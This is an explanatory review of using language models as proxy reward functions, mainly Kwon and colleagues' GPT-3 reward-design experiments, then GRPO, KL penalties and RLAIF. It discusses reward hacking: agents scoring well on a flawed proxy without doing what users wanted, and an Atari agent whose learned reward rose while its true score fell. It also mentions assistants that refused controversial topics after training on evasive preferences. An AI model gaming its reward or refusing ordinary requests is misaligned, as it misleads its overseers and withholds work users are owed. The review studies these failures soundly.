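# Language models as proxy reward functions: how well they train agents to do what users want

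## User objectives, proxy rewards and the language model's place in training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an *agent*, by giving its actions in an environment numerical scores and adjusting it so that high-scoring behavior becomes more frequent. Most of what people want from an agent has no ready-made score. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, can supply one. A user describes the wanted behavior in words, and the model converts the description into scores. A language model used this way is called a *proxy reward function*. An agent trained on its scores will usually learn to score well but may not do what the user had in mind. Research on these proxies is mostly about the difference between scoring well and doing what the user wanted.

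In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play DealOrNoDeal, a bargaining game in which two players divide a few books, hats and balls. The agent negotiates with a fixed partner program. Each player attaches private values to the items, and a deal is worth at most 10 points to either player. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible next move (propose a split, insist on one, agree, disagree, end the talks), given the negotiation so far. An *episode* is one complete negotiation. The *reward* is the number assigned to an episode, which in the original game is the agent's points. Information about the user's wishes reaches the agent only through the reward. After each episode, the training algorithm makes a *policy update*, adjusting the agent's internal weights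 so that moves from well-rewarded episodes become more probable and moves from poorly rewarded ones less probable.

A new hire who cares about a good relationship with the company might want a "versatile" negotiator. In one sample negotiation from Kwon and colleagues, the agent first asks for the book and the hat. The partner wants the hat, so the agent asks for the book and two balls instead, and the partner agrees. The agent ends with 2 points and the partner with 7. This looks fine as versatile bargaining despite the agent's low score, but a reward based on points would train the agent not to bargain this way.

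### Why the true reward is out of reach

It is hard to fix a proxy reward by writing a better formula. Kwon and colleagues defined a versatile agent as one that never suggests the same proposal twice, which a few lines of code can check. But an agent that asks for one ball, then two, then three, and refuses every counteroffer passes this test, while a sensible negotiator who returns to an earlier offer after learning what the other side values fails it. One could add a term for concessions, but then the agent may simply give everything away, and the designer has to decide how much concessions, points and variety should each count. Such weights are notoriously hard to get right, and agents are good at finding ways to score well without doing what the designer intended.

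The other remedy is to learn the formula from labeled examples, but this takes many labels. Kwon and colleagues trained a small network on three negotiations with yes/no labels. For "versatile", it learned to answer "no" 96% of the time. Most of its answers were correct, because about 70% of the negotiations in training were not versatile, but a reward that is almost always zero gives the agent very little to learn from. The network needed hundreds more labels to match a language model that had the same three examples with short explanations. Another user who wants a stubborn negotiator would have to collect a new set of labels.

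The *user objective* is what the user wants the agent to do, even if nobody has put it into words. The *true reward* is a score that would rank behavior exactly as the user objective does, and the *proxy reward* is the score that training uses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the true reward as $r^{\star}(x,y)$ and the proxy as $\tilde{r}(x,y)$, where $x$ is the situation and $y$ the behavior. The proxy counts as misspecified there if it does not preserve the ordering given by $r^{\star}$. A proxy that doubles every true score is therefore harmless, but one that ranks a stubborn negotiation above a versatile one is misspecified if the user wants versatility.

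The true reward is usually unobservable. The new hire can recognize versatile bargaining but cannot define it, and so cannot write it down as a reward function. The new hire also cannot read every transcript, because training runs through far more episodes than a person has time or patience for, and people's judgments are noisy and expensive.

Experimenters work around this by building a stand-in for the true reward and keeping it out of training. Kwon and colleagues used the no-repeats rule. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses one set of programming tests as the proxy reward and a separate "gold" set to measure the intended objective. A stand-in allows two measurements. *Labeling accuracy* is how often the proxy's reward matches the true reward on given behavior, and *agent accuracy* is how often the trained agent's behavior satisfies the true reward.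 Both are limited by how well the stand-in captures the user's objective. For example, high agent accuracy on "versatile" means that the agent rarely repeats itself, which may or may not be what a new hire meant.

This framing goes back to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind. It splits the problem in two: first learn *what* to achieve by fitting a reward model to the user's feedback, then learn *how* to achieve it by ordinary reinforcement learning on that model's scores. This makes it possible to inspect the reward separately from the agent, and the user doesn't have to comment on every move. The approach assumes, first, that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and, second, that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. For example,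 judging a negotiation from its transcript is easier than negotiating well. In 2018 the feedback came from people. Using a language model as the evaluator leaves the second assumption much as it was but changes the first, because the model has already finished most of its learning and the user now has to convey their intention in a prompt.

### Judge, labeler, author of code

*The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies that combine reinforcement learning with language models and gives reward design its own branch. Language models also supply rewards for training other language models. Across both settings, the model can be used in three places in training.

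A language model used as a *judge* scores episodes during training. In the setup of Kwon and colleagues, a program assembles a prompt from four parts: a description of the task, the user's description or examples of the objective, a text version of the episode, and a question about whether the episode satisfies the objective. The model outputs yes or no, a second program converts this to 1 or 0, and the policy update uses that number. This works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, but it requires at least one model call per episode throughout training. That is little computation for a few hundred negotiations, but much more for training a language model. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) used about 144,000 mathematics questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass would require scoring some 9.2 million answers. They used a trained reward model, which is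 one way to reduce the computation.

A *labeler* does its work a step earlier. The language model looks at two episodes or two answers and marks the better one, and a separate reward model learns to predict these marks. The usual recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each item a score and sets the probability that A beats B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

so a lead of one point means a predicted preference of 73%. The reward model then scores everything the policy produces. The cost is one call per labeled pair plus the training of the reward model. *CoRe* (2026) notes that complex robot tasks typically need a large number of preference labels, which is expensive when people supply them and is the main attraction of having a model do it. The instructions can stay nearly the same: the language models that labeled data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) worked from the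 human annotators' own guideline, lightly edited, with up to eight labeled pairs as examples.

In this arrangement, both the labeler and the reward model can introduce errors. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), language models compared pairs of paths through a small grid world. Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters did badly, mainly because they miscounted how often the path touched the goal. A labeler that cannot count would presumably struggle with repeated proposals too. GPT-4.1, which could run a few lines of Python, matched the true labels on all 100 sampled pairs. The reward model's errors get worse over time. Shao and colleagues point out that an old reward model may no longer suffice once the policy has changed, and they experimented with retraining theirs on the policy's new output mixed with 10% of the older data.

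As an *author*, the language model writes a program that computes the reward, so training needs no repeated model calls and a person can read and debug the reward. The *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025) lists these advantages next to the drawbacks. The first draft may contain bugs or work poorly, and an evolutionary search over many drafts gives better results but takes an extremely large amount of computation. These methods also often need the environment's source code, which is available for a simulated robot hand but not for a negotiation with a human employer. For an objective like "versatile", this approach brings back the original difficulty of reducing the objective to a formula, because the model applies its understanding of the word only when it writes the code that the agent then trains against.

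### From scores to a changed policy

How an error in the proxy affects the agent depends partly on how the update uses the scores. Shao and colleagues introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. Its predecessor, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. Instead of using a second network, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

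Suppose the negotiator is itself a language model that plays the same opening position eight times, and the judge gives 1 to two of the negotiations and 0 to the other six. The average score is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary, is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives +1.73 for the two approved negotiations and −0.58 for the other six. The update then makes the moves in the approved negotiations more likely and the moves in the others less likely.

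Several things follow for a proxy. A judge that adds the same bonus to every answer changes nothing, since the subtraction removes it. A judge that approves all eight, or none, produces zeros and no learning from that prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that with yes/no rewards the update equals the contrast between approved and rejected answers multiplied by the group's standard deviation,

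$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

with $k$ approvals in a group of $G$. That number peaks when the group splits evenly. On a collection of some 215,000 mathematics problems they put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight.

The formula also gives a rare approval a large weight, whether or not the judge was right. If the judge approves only one of the eight negotiations, that one gets +2.65, the largest value possible in a group of eight. This is right if the approval was deserved, because rare successes are worth learning from. If the judge was mistaken, the policy gets its strongest push per answer from the mistake. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, would give the same negotiation +0.875.

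The usual brake is a penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the trained policy has moved from the policy it started as. For each possible move, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these values using the new probabilities as weights. Suppose the negotiator, after a rejection, at first made a new offer half the time and repeated its old one half the time, and after training makes a new offer 90% of the time. Then

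$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

and it would be zero if nothing had changed. In the standard objective, training maximizes the average proxy reward minus β times this number. If the judge gives 1 for a new offer and 0 for a repeat, the average reward has gone up by 0.4. With β at 1 the penalty eats nearly all of that gain. With β at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, it takes away about 0.015 in this toy case and hardly matters.

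Shao and colleagues describe the KL penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of the reward model. But KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, so for the same distance, the penalty is equal whether the policy has become more versatile or better at fooling the reward model. Many implementations omit the penalty by setting its coefficient β to zero, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

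### What to expect of a language model as proxy

A language model trained on a large part of the internet's text has learned a good deal about how people behave and what they mean by words like "versatile". Kwon and colleagues therefore take the hopeful view that a few examples with a sentence of explanation can replace hundreds of labels, and that adapting to a new user takes only a new prompt. Leike and colleagues had speculated in 2018 that agents which had already learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation might need much less feedback to learn what a user wants. They listed natural language among the promising ways to give that feedback.

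Skeptics argue that a language model judge is another imperfect measure, and that training against it will expose its flaws. Wang and colleagues argue that AI feedback replaces a compressed version of human values with a compressed version of another model's approximation of them, including that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes along with real quality. Later, the policy reaches behavior that was rare in the evaluator's training, and surface features can dominate the score.

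Evidence for this pattern predates the use of language models as reward functions. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The reward model's scores kept rising while the actual game score fell sharply. But they also cite grid worlds, Atari games and motor control tasks where agents learned successfully from a learned reward, and they connect the failures with reward models that stay frozen while the agent changes. A language model that judges from a fixed prompt is also frozen unless someone intervenes. Wang and colleagues go further and treat reward hacking as an inevitable result of optimizing against a compressed objective. They call this a hypothesis, which seems appropriate. One has to measure how much optimization a particular judge can withstand before its scores become unreliable.

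The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns how well a language model evaluates ordinary negotiations and the second concerns negotiations that occur only because the judge rewards them. A judge could label nearly every transcript from an untrained agent correctly but wrongly reward a few odd ones, which the policy update would then make more common. So labeling accuracy at the start of training is weak evidence of agent accuracy at the end.

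## The first test: GPT-3 as the reward function

Before 2023, researchers who wanted to reward an agent for following instructions in words usually had to train a model first. Some trained one to predict whether an agent's actions matched a written description, and others fine-tuned language models on large amounts of human feedback. Kwon and colleagues skipped that training and used GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. They wrote a prompt for each user objective and let agents learn from GPT-3's answers. Pternea and colleagues call this the first study to use a large language model to design an agent's reward. The experiments are small, but the team defined almost every objective exactly and published the prompts, so readers can see fairly well where the good results come from.

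### One pass through the loop

In symbols, the judging step described earlier gives an episode $\tau$ the reward

$$r(\tau) = g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1\,\rho_2\,f(\tau)\,\rho_4)\big).$$

Here $\rho_1$ is the task description, $\rho_2$ is the user's part of the prompt, and $\rho_4$ is the closing question. The function $f$ turns the episode $\tau$ into text, and $g$ turns a "Yes" or "No" into 1 or 0. The user writes $\rho_2$ once, before training, and after that only $f(\tau)$ changes.

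The prompt for training a versatile negotiator begins with a description of the task, in which Alice and Bob split some books, hats and balls. Next come finished negotiations, each followed by the question "Is Alice a versatile negotiator?", an answer and a short reason, such as that she suggested different proposals. Then comes the new negotiation, in which Alice asks for the book and the hat, Bob wants the hat, and Alice repeats her request. The prompt ends with the same question, without an answer. GPT-3 outputs "No", $g$ returns 0, and the agent playing Alice updates its weights and starts another negotiation. If the output contains neither "Yes" nor "No", which rarely happened, the program skips the episode. Kwon and colleagues ran GPT-3 at temperature 0, which makes the model pick its most likely continuation, so the same transcript should always get the same reward.

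They compared GPT-3 with two baselines. Where the prompt contained examples, the baseline was a small network that learned from the same examples by ordinary supervised learning. The matrix games used no examples, so there the baseline was GPT-3 itself with the objective deleted from the prompt. They also trained agents on the true reward, to see what a perfect judge would achieve. The averages over objectives and three random seeds were:

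| Task | Labeling accuracy, baseline | Labeling accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, baseline | Agent accuracy, GPT-3 | Agent accuracy, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Agents trained on GPT-3's rewards beat the baseline agents by 35 percentage points on average. The spread around the task means is wide (±0.33 around 0.80 for DealOrNoDeal, for instance), and the model has to do quite different things in each of the three tasks.

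### A threshold in the Ultimatum Game

In the Ultimatum Game, one player, the Proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the Responder, accepts or rejects. If the Responder rejects, both get nothing. A Responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, but real people often reject offers they find unfair, and they differ in how low an offer they will accept. The agent played the Responder. Four of the user objectives were to reject any offer below a set threshold, which was 30% of the money, 60% of the money, $10 or $100. A fifth was to reject every split that isn't exactly even.

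Each example in the prompt contains a split, a statement that the Responder rejected it, and a question about whether that outcome was desirable, meaning that the Responder punished selfish behavior. The answer is "No" for rejecting $5.79 out of $10 and "Yes" for rejecting $0.22. With ten such examples, GPT-3 and the small network did about equally well. Kwon and colleagues then cut the prompt to one example and added a short explanation. GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the network, which was given the same example and could not process the explanation, got worse. The figures in the table presumably describe this second condition, since there was hardly any gap in the first.

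When Kwon and colleagues removed the explanation and left the single example, GPT-3's labeling accuracy fell by about 32 points and agent accuracy by about 29. That would put GPT-3 near 0.6, slightly below the network's 0.67. So in this game, GPT-3's advantage over supervised learning came from the explanation, which reads "P2 receives $0.22 < $3 so P2 should reject this offer" in the published prompt. Kwon and colleagues stress that they never state the user's objective explicitly. That is true in a narrow sense, but the explanation includes the $3 threshold, which is 30% of the $10 being split, and GPT-3 only had to compare new offers with it. The network had only one split and its label, which isn't enough for any learner to find a threshold.

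This result still has some value, because people find it natural to give a reason for one case, and GPT-3 could apply that reason to fifty new ones. But a user who can say "less than $3" could also have written a one-line reward function, which would have scored 100%.

We can learn little from the even-split objective. GPT-3 and the network both scored perfectly on it, most likely because randomly generated splits are almost never exactly even, so "reject" is nearly always right. Deleting the task description from the prompt had no consistent effect. Accuracy rose by 8 or 9 points with the single explained example and fell by 4 or 5 with the ten unexplained ones.

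### Textbook concepts in matrix games

In a matrix game, two players each choose between two actions at the same time, which gives four possible outcomes, each with a reward for both players. Kwon and colleagues used four classic games: Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. For these games, the prompt contained no examples, because they expected GPT-3's training data to have covered objectives such as fairness, so that naming the objective would be enough.

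Their version of Chicken has the outcomes (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0), with the first player's reward written first. They tested four objectives:

- *Total welfare* asks for the largest sum. The first three outcomes tie at 4.
- *Equality* asks for equal rewards. This selects (2, 2) and also (0, 0), where both players get nothing.
- *Rawlsian fairness* asks for the outcome that is best for whoever gets less, which is (2, 2).
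- *Pareto-optimality* asks for outcomes where neither player could gain without the other losing. Again the first three qualify.

The prompt lists the outcomes without naming the game. It also includes a question about which outcomes satisfy the objective, an instruction to think step by step, and the start of a definition ("Total welfare is") for the model to finish. GPT-3 defined three of the objectives correctly. It got Rawlsian fairness partly wrong, describing it as the least a player could get if the other player maximizes their own reward.

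GPT-3 did not always apply a definition correctly, even when it could state it. Its labeling accuracy averaged 0.61, with any answer that included a wrong outcome scored as zero. The prompt that only asked what the players should select averaged 0.19, little better than the roughly 0.125 expected from random answers. Accuracy fell for most objectives when the team scrambled the outcomes so that familiar pairs of actions led to unfamiliar rewards. GPT-3's lead over the baseline was 48 points in the usual order and 36 after scrambling. Kwon and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's training text included these games with their standard payoffs. If so, some of the accuracy came from memorization, and a user with a new kind of problem should expect worse results.

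The agents were more accurate than the labels they were trained on. An agent needs to learn only one correct outcome, so a judge that finds one of two correct outcomes can still train it perfectly, as long as it labels no wrong outcome as correct. Agents reached 100% for total welfare and equality and 75% for the other two objectives. Needing only one correct outcome also helped the baseline agents, which reached 54% with a judge that was given no information about what the user wanted.

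The matrix results are a bit weaker than they look, for two reasons. The team tuned the prompt's wording on Battle of the Sexes, one of the four test games. They also converted GPT-3's replies to prompts without examples into rewards by hand, because the replies varied so much in form. An automatic loop would have needed a program that could handle that variety.

### Negotiating styles in DealOrNoDeal

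DealOrNoDeal is the most demanding of the three tasks, and the only one in which GPT-3 had to evaluate the agent's behavior during training. A negotiation can last up to 100 steps. The agent, Alice, starts as a network trained to imitate human negotiators and then learns by REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes moves more likely in proportion to the reward they led to.

Kwon and colleagues tested three styles besides *versatile*. A *stubborn* Alice makes the same proposal repeatedly, a *competitive* one ends with more points than Bob, and a *push-over* ends with fewer. The prompt for each style contained three example negotiations, each with a yes or no answer and a brief reason.

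GPT-3 labeled more accurately than the small network for every style except versatile, where the network answered "no" almost every time and was about as accurate. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers came within 4 points of agents trained on the true reward, which reached only 0.84 themselves. For the competitive style, agents trained on the true reward pushed hard enough that more of their talks collapsed, which left both sides with zero and meant Alice had failed to beat Bob. The 0.84 therefore reflects both how well the training procedure worked and how good the reward was.

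The trained agents did behave differently from one another:

| Style | Alice's points minus Bob's | Share of Alice's utterances that were unique | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

These differences are in the right direction, and a new style required three examples and no new reward model. But the styles were easier to judge than their names suggest. The transcript includes both players' final points, so the model only has to compare two numbers to recognize a competitive or a push-over Alice. For the stubborn style, the explanation in the published prompt is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", which is almost word for word the definition of the style. Kwon and colleagues say they gave GPT-3 only examples and no definitions,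 but the explanations gave it much of the information a definition would have.

A sample negotiation shows what such a definition can miss. Alice and Bob each value the only hat at 7 points. A stubborn Alice repeatedly asks for the hat and one ball, Bob keeps asking for the hat, and neither gets anything. In the same situation, a competitive Alice insists on the hat and all three balls, Bob gives in, and she gets all 10 points. Kwon and colleagues motivate the stubborn style with the example of a working mother fighting for a livable wage. The stubborn agent satisfies the definition, but the mother would probably be unhappy with an agent that got her nothing.

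### How much the wording matters

If the method needed an expert to write each prompt, users would gain little over writing a reward function. Kwon and colleagues therefore varied one part of the stubborn prompt at a time. Labeling accuracy was 0.97 with the original prompt and averaged 0.91 when they replaced "stubborn" with "headstrong", "obstinate" or the rare word "froward". It averaged 0.93 with other example negotiations, including sets where all the answers were positive or all negative. Accuracy fell most when they changed the explanations, averaging 0.79 across good explanations, poor ones and none, which is still above the small network's 0.58.

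They call GPT-3 "quite robust" to the prompt. That seems fair for the keyword and the examples, but it is too generous for the explanations, where a drop from 0.97 to 0.79 means seven times as many wrong labels. The explanation is also the part an ordinary user is most likely to write badly. A negotiator who can recognize stubborn behavior but can't say what makes it stubborn would be worst off, and the method is supposed to help exactly this kind of user.

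In the Ultimatum Game, ten labeled examples were enough for the network to catch up with GPT-3. In DealOrNoDeal it needed hundreds of extra examples (the plot for the push-over style runs to 500), even though they were evenly divided between positive and negative cases, which made learning easier. The network's training data also came in a structured format that should have made its problem simpler than GPT-3's. The saving in labels is the paper's most convincing quantitative result. Even a user with a good formula in mind would rather explain three negotiations than label several hundred.

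The size of the language model mattered too. Kwon and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2, an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its labeling accuracy was 15 points lower than GPT-3's, but agent accuracy fell by 49 points, to slightly below the small network's. Subtracting these differences from GPT-3's DealOrNoDeal averages suggests that GPT-2 would label about 75% of cases correctly, while agents trained with it would do what the user wants about 31% of the time. Labeling accuracy evidently isn't enough to predict agent accuracy, because it also matters which labels are wrong.

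### Ten users and their own objectives

The experimenters wrote the objectives for all of these tests except a pilot study with ten people. Each person chose a negotiating style, either one of the four or one of their own, without knowing how the researchers had defined the four. Each then read ten sample negotiations, picked three as examples, and answered yes or no to whether each showed the style, with a short reason. These examples replaced the researchers' own in the prompt. Four people chose styles such as polite or compromising, two chose versatile, and four chose styles such as ambitious or competitive.

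The team trained two agents for each person. One used the person's original prompt, and the other used the same prompt with each yes and no swapped, so that GPT-3 would reward the opposite style. Both agents then played ten test negotiations, and the person rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent matched the chosen style. Agents trained with the original prompts averaged 3.72, and those trained with the swapped prompts averaged 1.56, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.001).

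This shows that users' examples steer the agent and that users can see the effect. Three explanations from non-experts were enough for GPT-3 to train an agent in the intended direction rather than the opposite one, without anyone having to define "considerate".

But the comparison is about as favorable to the method as one could construct, since someone who asked for a considerate agent should give a terrible rating to one trained to be the opposite. The people did not rate an ordinary agent with no trained style, one trained on the small network's labels, or one trained with a simple handwritten rule. An ordinary agent might have scored 2 or 3.5, and the method's value to a user depends heavily on which. The average of 3.72 is also a fair way below 5, with a standard deviation of 1.2. And the hundred ratings of each kind of agent came from only ten people, each judging their own style.

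The agents in the pilot exchanged structured moves instead of talking, so they could be "polite" only through their offers. The pilot therefore did not test whether GPT-3 would reward courtesy in a conversation or notice insincerity.

### Where the design limits the conclusion

The experiments give much stronger support to the claim that a language model can label simple behavior than to the claim that it can serve as a reward over a long training run.

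In the Ultimatum Game and the matrix games, the team saved money by asking GPT-3 for all its labels in batches and storing them, so the agent trained against a fixed table. It could choose only between accepting and rejecting an offer, or among four joint outcomes. If GPT-3 mislabeled an outcome, the agent might learn the mistake, but it could not discover new behavior that GPT-3 would wrongly reward. These two tasks therefore can't test whether optimization finds weaknesses in a language model's judgment.

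DealOrNoDeal could in principle test for reward hacking, since an agent can produce many strange negotiations. But Alice trained on only 250 starting positions, once each. Kwon and colleagues also report labeling accuracy as an average over training, which would make a late decline hard to see. They mention reward hacking as one possible reason an agent trained on GPT-3's labels might outscore one trained on the true reward, but they did not try to provoke it. The good agreement at the end of these short runs is encouraging, but a run a hundred times longer might look different.

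Kwon and colleagues also list the yes/no reward as a limitation. An Alice who beats Bob by one point gets the same 1 as an Alice who beats him by ten, and an almost versatile negotiation gets the same 0 as a completely rigid one. The reward gives the agent no signal that it is getting closer. They suggest using the probability that the model assigns to each answer, so that an 80% "Yes" would give a reward of 0.8. They leave it to future work to test whether those probabilities track how well the behavior fits the objective.

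The supervised baseline was at a disadvantage. It started from random weights, trained on between one and ten examples, and could not use the explanations, which turned out to matter most. It had one advantage in the Ultimatum Game, where the team kept whichever version of the network scored best on the test cases. Still, beating it mainly shows that a model with prior knowledge and a stated reason learns faster than a network with neither. A comparison with a programmer who reads the same three explanations and writes the reward in code would have been more informative. The programmer would easily win on the constructed objectives, since each fits in a line or two of code.

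Experiments of this kind can measure accuracy only when a program can check the objective, but those are the objectives for which users least need a language model. Kwon and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added the pilot because of it. Their tables are good evidence that a language model can replace a few hundred labels when the objective is simple. For objectives that nobody has written down, the evidence is limited to the pilot, which had ten participants and used a lenient comparison.

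### After GPT-3

Kwon and colleagues used a version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, that is no longer available. OpenAI announced that it would be unavailable from January 4, 2024. Kwon and colleagues' code and prompts are public, so anyone could run the three tasks with a current model, but nobody seems to have published a replication. A replication would take few resources and be worth doing, particularly with longer training and, in the user study, an agent with no assigned style.

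Indirect evidence suggests that newer models would label more accurately. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) used language models to compute rewards from negotiations and compared a smaller and a larger version of Google's PaLM 2. On one of the two error measures, the larger model's average error was 0.06 against the smaller model's 0.55 for trading fruit, and 0.07 against 0.29 for scheduling meetings. But for meeting negotiations that ended in a valid agreement, the larger model did slightly worse (0.11 against 0.09). *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (2024) tested how well models understand negotiation dialogues and found GPT-4 the best and most robust, though it had room for improvement in most tasks. On key comprehension tasks, smaller open models did no better than always giving the most common answer, so a judge of that quality would resemble the network that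 kept answering "no".

Understanding a preference is a different ability from acting on it, and even recent models act on preferences inconsistently. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) had language models play the Ultimatum Game with assigned attitudes such as greedy or selfless. In a follow-up with four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, selfless proposers did not consistently keep the small share their attitude implied. The follow-up used only ten games per condition, and the models were playing rather than judging, so the result is at most a reason not to assume that the game has become trivial for these models.

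*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) is the closest successor, and it addresses the weakest part of the original study, the users' own explanations. A language model interviewed each user about an agent's behavior, and the user criticized examples and worked out what they actually preferred. A second language model then evaluated new behavior, with the whole dialogue as its prompt. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9–12% more accurate than the same kind of judge without the reflective dialogue, and it needed fewer examples than supervised learning. This fits the finding that explanations matter most, and it makes sense to help users improve their explanations if the first ones are poor. It's also a better test than the pilot, because it compares the method with a plausible alternative. However, the gain is in the judge's accuracy,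 so it's still unclear how much better an agent trained on its scores would become.

In much of the later work on rewards for agents, the language model writes code instead of answering a question after each episode. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), for example, a programmer supplies the reward for completing the task, and the language model writes an additional reward function for the user's preference. This would suit a user who wants a deal and a say in how the agent negotiates it. In the original experiments, GPT-3's judgment of the agent's style replaced the points entirely, so a stubborn agent lost no reward if the talks failed.

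Other researchers train models without an LLM judge. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models on whether they won or lost, partly to avoid "expensive or noisy LLM judges". *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) rewards a 30-billion-parameter negotiator for its economic results. On held-out tests, the trained agent obtained more than twice the reward of much larger general-purpose models, including a high-reasoning version of GPT-5.4. This is probably the better approach for a user who wants the best price, since the reward is a number that needs no interpretation. The new hire who wants to stay on good terms with the company has no such number to use as a reward, and for that user the question Kwon and colleagues asked is still open.

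## AI feedback and rubrics in the training of language models

Like the new hire who wants versatile bargaining, developers who train a chatbot usually want qualities that no program can compute, in their case helpfulness and harmlessness. The setup is much like the negotiation game. The user's prompt is the situation, the model's answer is the episode, and the reward arrives once, after the last word. Because no simple rule like "never repeat a proposal" can serve as the true reward, researchers ask people to compare the answers, have a language model grade them against a fixed rubric (a written list of criteria), or give the trained model a test with an answer key. These measures sometimes disagree.

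Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human labels, typically tens of thousands of them. A later method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), uses labels from a language model instead.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The team, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted an assistant that handles harmful requests well, without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten principles in plain English and had a language model apply it.

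Training has two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to elicit something harmful. In one example, the user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the model recommends an app. A program then prompts the model to criticize its answer in light of a principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. This repeats several times with randomly drawn principles, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the final rewrites. This stage uses no reward. It is meant to bring the model close enough to the wanted behavior that reinforcement learning, the second stage, finds good answers to reinforce.

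In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picks the better one in a multiple-choice question that includes a principle. Bai and colleagues used these labels only for harmlessness and took the labels for helpfulness from people. They trained a single reward model on both sets of labels, then used its scores to train the policy.

Crowdworkers who compared answers from different models preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human harm labels, and found it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Some of this improvement probably comes from a change in instructions. In the team's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss anything controversial. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told the raters to prefer the less evasive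 of two equally harmless answers, so the older models were tested on a slightly different objective from the one they had learned. AI feedback has a real advantage here, because rewriting ten sentences to change the objective is much easier than collecting all the labels again. But the crowdworkers' preference is weaker evidence that a language model recognizes harm better than people do.

Bai and colleagues also tested the labeler directly on 438 pairs of answers, in which they had picked the better answer themselves. Larger models chose correctly more often, and writing out their reasoning first helped considerably. At 52 billion parameters, they approached but did not clearly match the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

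### Turning a model's preferences into rewards

Constitutional AI combined self-revision, AI labels and human labels, which makes it hard to say what the AI labels contributed. At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained a small model, PaLM 2 XS, on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue, and giving harmless answers in dialogue. For each task, one policy learned from human labels and another from the labels of a much larger model, PaLM 2 L.

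The labeler's prompt contains instructions, a post and two candidate summaries, and ends with "Preferred Summary=". Lee and colleagues take the probabilities that the labeler assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and rescale them to add up to one. This gives a graded label, such as 0.6 for the first summary and 0.4 for the second. With their best prompt for summaries, the labeler first explains which summary is more coherent, accurate and complete, and the program inserts this explanation before "Preferred Summary=".

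The order of the two summaries affects which one the labeler prefers. When Lee and colleagues swapped them, PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18% of the pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 XS did this for 56% of the pairs, nearly always choosing the second. They therefore ran the labeler on each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the scores. If summary A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. If a labeler always gives 0.1 to the first summary and 0.9 to the second, averaging removes the bias but makes every label 0.5, which leaves the reward model nothing to learn from.

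The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn scores whose differences reproduce these labels. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the differences between scores. If every score were ten points higher, the scores would fit the labels just as well. They can therefore rank two answers without indicating whether either is good enough.

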